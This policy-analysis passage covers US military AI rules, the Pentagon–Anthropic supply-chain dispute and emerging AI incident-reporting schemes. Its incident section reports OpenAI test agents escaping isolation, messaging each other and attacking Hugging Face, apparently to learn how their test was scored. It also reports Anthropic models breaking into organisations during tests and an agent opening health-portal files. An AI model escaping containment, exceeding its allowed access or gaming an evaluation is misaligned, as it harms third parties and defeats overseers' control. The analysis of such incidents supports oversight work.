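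Other military guidance is already moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

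Hegseth had until 3 September to issue the revised directive. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the centre of an argument over how the armed forces use AI. No revision seems to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the department can say what it would change. Trump's order did not require the Pentagon to publish the update, so an unpublished version may exist. Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September. If he has not revised the directive, the command is working under rules that the president considered out of date.

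### Anthropic's two limits

The rules on autonomous weapons are also central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department began using the company's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, according to the court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

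After negotiations failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 4 March 2026. It was the first time the department had done this to an American AI developer. Trump also banned the government from using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company also says the government punished it for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and that a model trained to refuse certain tasks might fail in combat. The government had some evidence for this worry. According to the court opinion described in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk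 Designation*, Claude had refused requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

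The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeal covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, and that its training methods could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling forced contractors to either accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats.

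On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before. The court does not appear to have decided yet. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and contracts, but contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

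The appeals court's reasoning could discourage developers from training limits into AGI. Such limits stay in a model after the developer loses access to it, so they might still constrain a thief or a reckless user. They could also make a weapon fail when soldiers need it. But if the Pentagon treats every trained refusal as a supply risk, developers who want its business will have a reason to leave out even those that a careful commander would want.

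The exclusion also reduces readiness. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company, and METR's study of faster AI research took place inside that company. The withdrawal has also been slow. The department gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, to end all work involving Anthropic. Engineers could perhaps have removed Claude before this administrative deadline, but an agency that had lost confidence in an AGI would want to remove it within hours.

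Nguyen says neither the dispute nor NSPM-11 has settled who may set limits on military use of AI, and he wants Congress to set them. The executive now decides which uses are lawful and can drop a supplier that refuses one, though Lin's ruling limits how far it can punish that supplier elsewhere. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers, and would not depend on which company had the best model that year.

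### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, to match the executive branch's new name for AI. The Vanguard USA reports that the rules on security, procurement and responsible use stay the same. The office's programmes, contracts and partnerships continue, and Stanley still runs it. He reports to Under Secretary Emil Michael, as the head of the office has since August 2025.

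However, less information about the office is now public. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, although earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that the armed forces use for intelligence and command. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left that post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

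These staff changes matter for AGI because Stanley's office has to assess the department's major AI systems and would run the AGI programme that Representative Harrigan proposed. Both tasks will be harder if those senior jobs are empty. However, staff changes are normal in a reorganisation, and the renaming may not have caused these.

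## Changes to doctrine, command and training

Armed forces would have to change how they fight, command and train to make good use of AGI, and military writers have proposed changes to all three. Nobody has used AGI in a war, so these writers argue mostly from history, simple models and early experience with today's AI systems.

### Four contests that AGI could change

Mitre left open how AGI would shift the military balances he named. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), RAND's Zachary Burdette and six co-authors offer a preliminary answer for four contests: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus delegated command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace. They advise American forces to look for ways to use AI to field larger numbers, deceive opponents, delegate command and withstand cyberattacks.

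The case for quantity rests on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes a contest between 300 advanced autonomous fighters and 950 simpler drones. If each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left.

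RAND takes the nine-to-one ratio from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51D Mustang of 1945, and suggests that neither side could expect a much bigger advantage over a capable enemy. It also estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. With equal budgets, the side buying robots could have 4.7 times as many aircraft, so the other side's aircraft would have to be more than 22 times as lethal (4.7 squared) to win. One comparison between two aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence that an AGI could never design an aircraft that lethal.

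The law also assumes that all the aircraft can fight at once. If the 950 drones arrived in three equal waves, the fighters would destroy every one and still have about 238 left. A force that relied on numbers would need enough range, bases and coordination to attack together, and commanders who would accept losing hundreds of aircraft in a day.

Cheap aircraft also suit the faster design cycle that Lavelle expects from AGI. He argues in his Modern War Institute essay that the Pentagon should buy short-lived weapons steadily and move money from maintenance to production, so that factories stay busy and units get newer designs. He points out that the Mustang succeeded only after pilots complained about its range and altitude and engineers gave it a better engine. The example supports his case for feedback from the front but does not show that crews could retrain every few weeks.

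To help forces hide, RAND proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that hiders will keep an advantage because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But that describes the worst case, and a finder might often manage with a good approximation. RAND also makes a simpler and better argument, that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have. Lavelle's plan to connect every military platform by satellite could make forces easier to find, because a unit that transmits everything it sees may reveal its location.

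A cyber attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. RAND thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. But armed forces keep old software for decades, and an attacker's AI can search it for flaws too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the phrase "offense-defense balance" for both the difficulty of an attack and the damage it does. AI could increase both, making successful attacks rarer but more damaging, especially if an enemy took over the AI that guarded a network.

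### How mission command works

Under mission command, a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose the means. US Army doctrine, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, says it "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". Suppose a brigade commander orders a company to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river before dark. If the company commander sees the enemy heading for a ford two miles away, he can move his company there without asking, because he knows the aim is to stop the crossing.

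Mission command works only if subordinates are well trained and can tell what their superior would want in situations the order does not cover. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. An AI ordered to stop a river crossing might breach a dam upstream and flood a town. No commander would think to forbid a trained officer from doing this.

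RAND expects commanders to keep delegating decisions under mission command after AGI arrives, according to ScienceBlog, because headquarters and frontline units will still know different things, however intelligent each becomes. An enemy can also jam the links between them, which could cut units off from a single system directing the whole battle.

### When human approval becomes a formality

A commander states an aim, an AI proposes plans, staff officers check them, the commander approves them, and units carry them out. If the AI speeds up only the planning, unchecked plans accumulate.

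A headquarters with four reviewers can check 12 plans an hour for small operations, such as striking a radar or moving a convoy, if each plan takes one reviewer 20 minutes. More generally, if *R* reviewers receive *P* plans an hour, they have 60*R*/*P* minutes for each plan.

| Plans per hour | Time available for each plan | Share that four reviewers could check fully | Reviewers needed to check them all |
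|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 minutes | 100% | 4 |
| 120 | 2 minutes | 10% | 40 |
| 1,200 | 12 seconds | 1% | 400 |

An officer who has two minutes to review a target might confirm that no friendly troops are near it, but in 12 seconds he can do little more than press a button. Approval becomes a formality when reviewers lack the time to find a reason to refuse. A headquarters could test for this in an exercise by mixing deliberately flawed plans with sound ones. If officers approved both at the same rate, their approval would be worthless as a check.

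The number of bad plans that get past review grows faster than the total number of plans. Suppose that 2% of plans contain a serious error and that a full check catches 90% of these errors. At 12 fully checked plans an hour, a bad plan gets through about once every 42 hours. At 120 plans an hour, if the four reviewers check a random tenth and let the rest through, a bad plan gets through about every 27 minutes, even though the AI's error rate is the same.

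Real reviewers might do worse. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people tend both to mistrust machines and to trust them too much. An officer who has just approved 200 good plans may well pay less attention to the next one.

Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* reports that operators in a 2025 Army exercise approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. That might be enough time if they had studied the target beforehand, but too little if they were seeing it for the first time.

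Officers do not always have to rush their reviews when there are many strikes. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College writes in Small Wars Journal that AI helped American forces plan and execute over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. If his figure is right, they averaged about one strike every four minutes, and five reviewers on duty at all times could have given each one 20 minutes. Strikes come in bursts and some targets move, so the work would have required more than five reviewers, but a military that wanted careful reviews could have staffed them.

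### What each remedy costs in speed

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest way to check more plans, but it would not make each check faster. The headquarters would need 40 reviewers to check 120 plans an hour, and each check would still take 20 minutes. If the enemy moved every 15 minutes, the checks would always finish too late.

The headquarters could instead fully check the 12 most dangerous plans each hour and let the other 108 go ahead, so that only a tenth of the plans would be slower. However, if the AI did the sorting, an error in a plan could also affect how the plan was ranked. For example, a system that mistook a hospital for a warehouse would also rank a strike on it as routine.

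A third approach, which Lacey attributes to the AI company Scale, puts people "on the loop", meaning that they set objectives and limits beforehand and intervene when needed. Plans within those limits need no further approval, so people cause delay only before the battle, when officers write and test the limits, and during it, when someone intervenes. This is close to ordinary mission command and has the same difficulty with situations that the commander did not foresee.

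A second AI could check the first one's plans within seconds, but it might miss the same problems. *The Digital Battle Staff*, on the independent website Herding Cats, reports that in 180 experiments by researchers at Google and MIT, errors multiplied 17.2 times in decentralised teams of AI agents and 4.4 times in centralised ones, compared with an agent working alone. The tasks weren't military, so the exact numbers may not apply to military planning, but the results suggest that adding agents can add mistakes.

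Armed forces could also redesign their staffs. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the 200-year-old system of separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and supply is too slow for AI agents. They want smaller, more adaptable staffs. A smaller staff would spend less time on handovers, but it would also have fewer people to notice a bad plan.

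Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, proposes that the armed forces assess how well people and AI work together under uncertainty, as well as how reliable the model is. These assessments would take up exercise time but need not slow forces down in battle. They might show, for example, that a slightly less accurate model led to better decisions because officers could tell when it was wrong.

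The best combination is probably to set limits in advance and reserve full checks for the most dangerous plans. This keeps most of the speed, and officers can tighten the limits if an exercise shows that errors are getting through.

### Lacey's last order

Lacey thinks that none of these remedies would survive a war between two militaries with AGI. He argues that AI will control at least the decisive early battles, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. People would still decide whether to start a war, partly because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. They would also write the commander's intent, which would be "humanity's last order" and might run to tens of thousands of pages. AI agents at every level would interpret it once fighting began.

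Lacey's evidence is his claim that the Maven targeting system made targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again. These figures suggest that AI can find targets quickly, but they don't show that a force without human supervision would beat one with some. Lacey concedes that AGI systems may collapse when they encounter something outside their training data, and without supervision people might not notice in time.

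A pause also matters less when a weapon takes a long time to reach its target. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, a 30-second check adds 5% to the strike time. The same check could give an incoming missile time to sink a ship, or a cyberattack time to disable a network. Lacey's argument is therefore stronger for close-range defence than for a whole campaign.

A last order would also be politically dangerous. If the enemy offered a ceasefire on the first afternoon, a president would need a way to stop the machines. In Lacey's scheme, higher-level AI agents can override lower ones, but he does not explain how a person could change the aim during the opening battle.

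*Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls command "the essential human task in war". The paper uses the term to cover everything from designing an operation to coordinating local violence. Lacey would have people design the operation and machines coordinate the violence, so the disagreement is mainly about command once fighting has begun.

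### What officers would have to learn

Lacey wants military schools to teach more about war, even though machines would do more of the fighting. Officers writing the commander's intent would have to anticipate situations that a human subordinate could have handled as they arose, and write down moral limits that past orders left unstated. He wants them to learn how AI systems interpret instructions, and to work with AI to test their plans in thousands of simulations.

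Officers would need judgment to check an AI's plans, but they have learned much of it by doing the staff work that AI would take over. A captain who has never planned a convoy may not see why an AI's convoy plan will fail. Schools could have students make a plan by hand before comparing it with the AI's, though this would take time from other training.

Educating officers also takes a long time. Majors do much of the planning in a large headquarters, and American officers usually take about ten years to reach that rank, so most of the majors of 2032 are already in uniform. A college can add a course on AI within a year or two, but officers still need about ten years to gain a major's experience.

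### Whether existing frameworks can manage AGI

Ben Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) that better schools and staffs will not be enough, because conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. He says the engineers responsible for AGI would soon be unable to understand its code, and their methods for controlling AI would stop working. He expects a "phantasmal war" that people can barely perceive, in which the collapse of a shared sense of reality does more damage than bombs. He calls for a new philosophy of war, "techno-eschatology", concerned with winning the race to AGI while avoiding the end of civilisation.

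Zweibelson supports this with analogies, other writers' predictions and an invented scenario in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours a Chinese AGI judges an attack almost certain and responds, and the two destroy nearly all advanced technology. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), Zweibelson thought superintelligent machines were decades if not centuries away, but he now expects AGI within a decade.

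The best reply to Zweibelson is that existing theory explains his own scenario well. It is an example of the instability on Mitre's list, for which strategists have developed partial answers over generations, such as advance notice and direct communication. Zweibelson also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but a force could manage a system about as able as a good officer by testing it, limiting its authority and monitoring it.

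Owen Daniels applies the older approach more systematically in *The "AI RMA"*. A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in technology and organisation that transforms how armies fight, and Daniels looks for four elements of one: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and new organisations. He finds that in the near term AI is more likely to complete an earlier revolution, which joined sensors to precise long-range weapons, than to start a new one. China's military press has discussed the same question. One article (*PLA Daily translation*) says many people believe that large models can only improve existing weapons and cannot bring about a true military revolution.

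Daniels's finding concerns nearer-term AI, so it does not show what AGI would do. Zweibelson's objection still applies to any method that depends on a person understanding the plan. If reviewers could not follow an AGI's reasoning even with unlimited time, more reviewers and better education would not help. Existing frameworks would still leave a commander to either withhold authority from the system and lose speed, or use it without knowing what it would do.

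### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robots and autonomous systems to all the armed services. A four-star officer will lead it. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a task, and last added one in 2019. Hegseth credited the spread of cheap, precise weapons partly to "superintelligence", a term the administration uses broadly.

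He said that the armed forces need both quality and quantity, which fits RAND's advice only if both are funded. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and counter-drone defences as part of an effort to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

The Autonomous Warfare Command will have "service-like authorities", which suggests that it will buy and develop equipment as the Army or Navy does. Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, will guide it in its first year while Hegseth looks for a commander. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also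 set up its own component of the command. This should make it harder for the services to leave work on autonomy to others.

The command's opening date is less certain. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, a post on the fringe website From the Trenches World Report, gives a target of October 2027 and says Congress must approve. A president can establish a combatant command without a congressional vote, but Congress controls the money and would probably have to pass a law to give the command wider buying powers, as it did for Special Operations Command.

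The Army has reorganised for an imagined war before. In the 1950s, it rebuilt its divisions into small, dispersed battle groups to survive on a nuclear battlefield. War on the Rocks recounts that these "Pentomic" units were too small for sustained combat and their command posts too scattered to direct them, and that the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions. The new command is safer in one respect, because it adds to the existing forces instead of replacing them. Its value also does not depend on AGI, because drones are already important in Ukraine.

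Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich will lead. Infostart's *Itt a sci-fi-hadsereg* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects the study's findings within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the speech, the findings are due on 28 January 2027, three days before the Steering Committee's report to Congress. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons, so officials should check any recommendation to buy more such weapons against independent tests.

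## The Super Intelligence Force and the reporting of AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked another company's computers. The attack was far smaller than those in RAND's simulated crises, but it showed how long people can take to discover that an AI system is behind an attack. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, a new official name for AI and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which is designing a way for developers to report such incidents.

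### Nine days to identify the attacker

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the model library Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and press coverage.

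| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, publish their findings | 46 |

OpenAI did not realise that its agents were behind the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended. Officials could already have learned of the attack from the announcement by Hugging Face, the victim. But even the strictest duty to report could not have made OpenAI tell them any sooner that its agents were responsible. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players learn who attacked them after a week, which now seems slightly too soon.

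Other incidents took longer to emerge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A break-in during April would have been 91 to 120 days old by then.

An AI agent also opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In a case like this, the government that most urgently needs to know may not be the developer's own. If incidents were reported only to the US government, Australian officials would have to rely on it to warn them.

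### The voluntary review of new models

Before the July attack, the White House had ordered a system for examining dangerous models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and developers would voluntarily give the government access to those models. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

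The 60 days ended on 1 August, nearly three weeks after the attack. Even a finished test might not have helped much, because it measures what a model can do. If the NSA had known that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers, someone would still have had to tell it that they had escaped.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The one-page agreement commits each company to four layers of control:

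1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

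The first layer describes what went wrong in July. But none of the four layers requires a company to report anything to the government, so a company could keep every promise in the Accord without telling officials about an escaped model.

The outside audit could be valuable, although Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but those auditors follow common accounting standards, and since the Enron scandal a federal board has inspected the firms that audit public companies. AI auditing has little standardization or oversight of this kind yet. In October 2026 California passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

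The Accord had no deadlines until members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they agreed on.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
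| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The Force's own report is due on 12 February. By then, an auditor hired on the last day of December would have had 43 days to examine the company, and the standards might be 12 days old. The Force can therefore report whether the companies have set up the four layers but will have little evidence of whether the layers work.

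A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators or private parties could sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices if it broke its public commitments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act against a listed company whose conduct made its statements materially misleading. A court could decide more easily whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its controls were "robust". The law firm adds that the four layers might also come to be treated as normal practice in government contracts and by insurers and courts, even for companies that did not sign.

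The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A clear legal exemption for sharing incident reports would give the companies' lawyers less reason to object.

### A new name and perhaps a new legal definition

Executive Order 14434, also of 29 September, introduced "Super Intelligence" as the executive branch's new name for AI. For now the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", and the order places no duties on companies. The order states that frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the older term came into use (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

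The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence to the president. The proposal must reflect those frontier abilities and consider whether the new definition should replace the existing legal definition of AI. Only Congress can make that change. If Congress adopted a definition covering only very capable systems, laws that now apply to all AI might stop applying to simpler systems.

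The new name also makes official warnings less informative. An "SI incident" could be a chatbot leaking a customer's address or a model copying itself onto a foreign server. Officials designing a reporting form would do better to ask what the system did, what it can do and whether anybody can still stop it.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on 4 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and that former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government.

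CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists who is responsible for each part of the work.

| Work | Leader | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and response | Emil Michael | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
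| Carrying out the Accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence and national cyber director |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser |

The Force has commissioned the risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which is the subject closest to the problem of a model that escapes.

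Sacks may be an awkward choice to lead the study. Lennett writes that in May he reportedly dismissed a draft of the June executive order as "just something doomers wanted". A sceptic who found serious danger might persuade other sceptics, but readers would have more reason to trust a reassuring report if the council also published any dissenting opinions.

Michael's group will design the reporting system. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the system is meant to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The charter also reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require these reports. The White House says the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

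The Force's leaders nevertheless addressed developers as though they already had a duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports their warning that they would not tolerate late notification, weak corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means using existing laws.

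The charter established the Force for 120 days, until 12 February 2027. The president can extend it, but a committee of senior officials with other jobs cannot run a reporting system, which will need a permanent office with staff on duty at night to receive reports.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance measures, and act as the department's main contact with the Force. According to the National Law Review, the task force's members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division.

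The memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. That focus helps if somebody steals a model or uses one for fraud. It fits July's attack less well, because the main federal computer crime law generally punishes people who intentionally break into a system, and OpenAI apparently did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

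At the task force's request, prosecutors will have to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could stop two offices from working on the same case without knowing it, but the National Law Review expects the requirement to slow investigations. The task force also takes over the work of an earlier group, which the attorney general formed in January to challenge state AI laws. Some states require developers to report incidents, so the department could rely on those reports while suing to overturn the laws that require them.

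### What developers would have to report

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and co-authors, examined the federal government's ability to handle three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign state that steals a model, and a user who bypasses a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs was in force at the time, but it did not create a general duty to report incidents. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

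Michael's list of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks matches the second and third of these emergencies well. It does not mention loss of control, although an escaped agent that attacks another company would presumably count as a hack. An agent that escaped and hid without attacking anybody might not be covered unless the Force defines "other issues" broadly.

Developers might not have to report an attack like July's under California's law on frontier AI, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The law, as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control qualifies as an incident only if it causes death or injury, though other parts of the definition cover catastrophic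 harm and some models that deceive their developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. If both this law and California's had covered the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's report would have been due in New York on 23 July, 12 days before the California deadline of 4 August. Even a deadline of a few minutes would not have produced a report before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. A duty to monitor test environments could have helped more, because monitoring might have alerted OpenAI during the attack.

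Victims of AI incidents should report them too. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An office that received Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked every large developer that day whether it was running a hacking test.

### Who could judge a report

Someone has to decide quickly which reports matter. If six companies each reported ten jailbreaks a day, the government would receive about 1,800 reports a month. If each took an hour to assess, the government would need about 11 full-time analysts for that task alone, and a report of an escaped agent could sit unread among hundreds of minor ones. Developers could avoid this by calling the government immediately about a loss of control or a stolen model and sending the other reports in a weekly file.

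The NSA has the most obvious expertise in hacking, and the June order already gives it a role in judging models, but other agencies would have to assess a biological threat. On 3 December, officials and the six companies repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This suggests the government can evaluate at least some technical claims, though it is unclear from the statement how much of the analysis came from the companies.

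Developers also have to trust whoever receives their reports. Anthropic would send its reports to a system designed by Michael, a senior official in the department that has designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's lawyers might worry that a candid report would appear in the next court filing. Every developer has a similar worry about Ferguson, whose agency could investigate it, and about the Justice Department's task force, which exists partly to organise cases against companies.

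American aviation has dealt with this conflict by separating the two jobs. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report lesser mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. Airlines must still report accidents immediately to a separate federal investigator. AI developers could likewise be protected when they report near misses and have a strict duty to report serious incidents. Without that duty, a company might use the protected channel to conceal negligence.

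### Who could stop a dangerous system

In July, OpenAI contained its own agents once it knew about them, so the government did not have to force it to. Official power matters more if a company denies that its model is responsible, refuses to shut it down because customers depend on it, or has lost control of it and somebody else's data centre has to disconnect the machines. The Force can coordinate agencies, but its charter cannot give it new legal powers. The FTC and the Justice Department can investigate and go to court, usually after the damage has happened.

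Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. An official who mistakenly used this power to shut down a model that hospitals used could harm patients within hours. Congress could reduce this danger by letting officials first halt a training run or test, and by requiring stronger evidence and quick court review before they cut off public access. A power limited to deployment would not have covered July's attack, which began in a test.

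Officials would also need to practise. July's attack started on a Saturday, so a realistic exercise might begin with a weekend call from a developer that has lost track of several hundred agents. The players would have to decide who calls the victims, who can order a data centre to disconnect the agents, and who informs other governments, including through the new incident channel with Beijing. The organisers could set a time limit for each step so that players could fail, unlike those in RAND's games.

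In November, members of the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response body after AI failures. Its members will use their contacts to assess the causes and inform Congress. This could lead to better legislation, but the caucus cannot shut anything down.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for binding rules is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California). It shares several of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build better ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without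 him.

| | The Accord | The Force's planned reporting system | The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is reportedly revising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed, voluntary | In design | A bill |
| Incident reports to the government | Not in the four layers | Early warnings and standard notifications | Yes, expanded |
| Outside checks | An auditor the company hires | Not yet settled | Independent evaluation, plus audits of AI-driven AI research |
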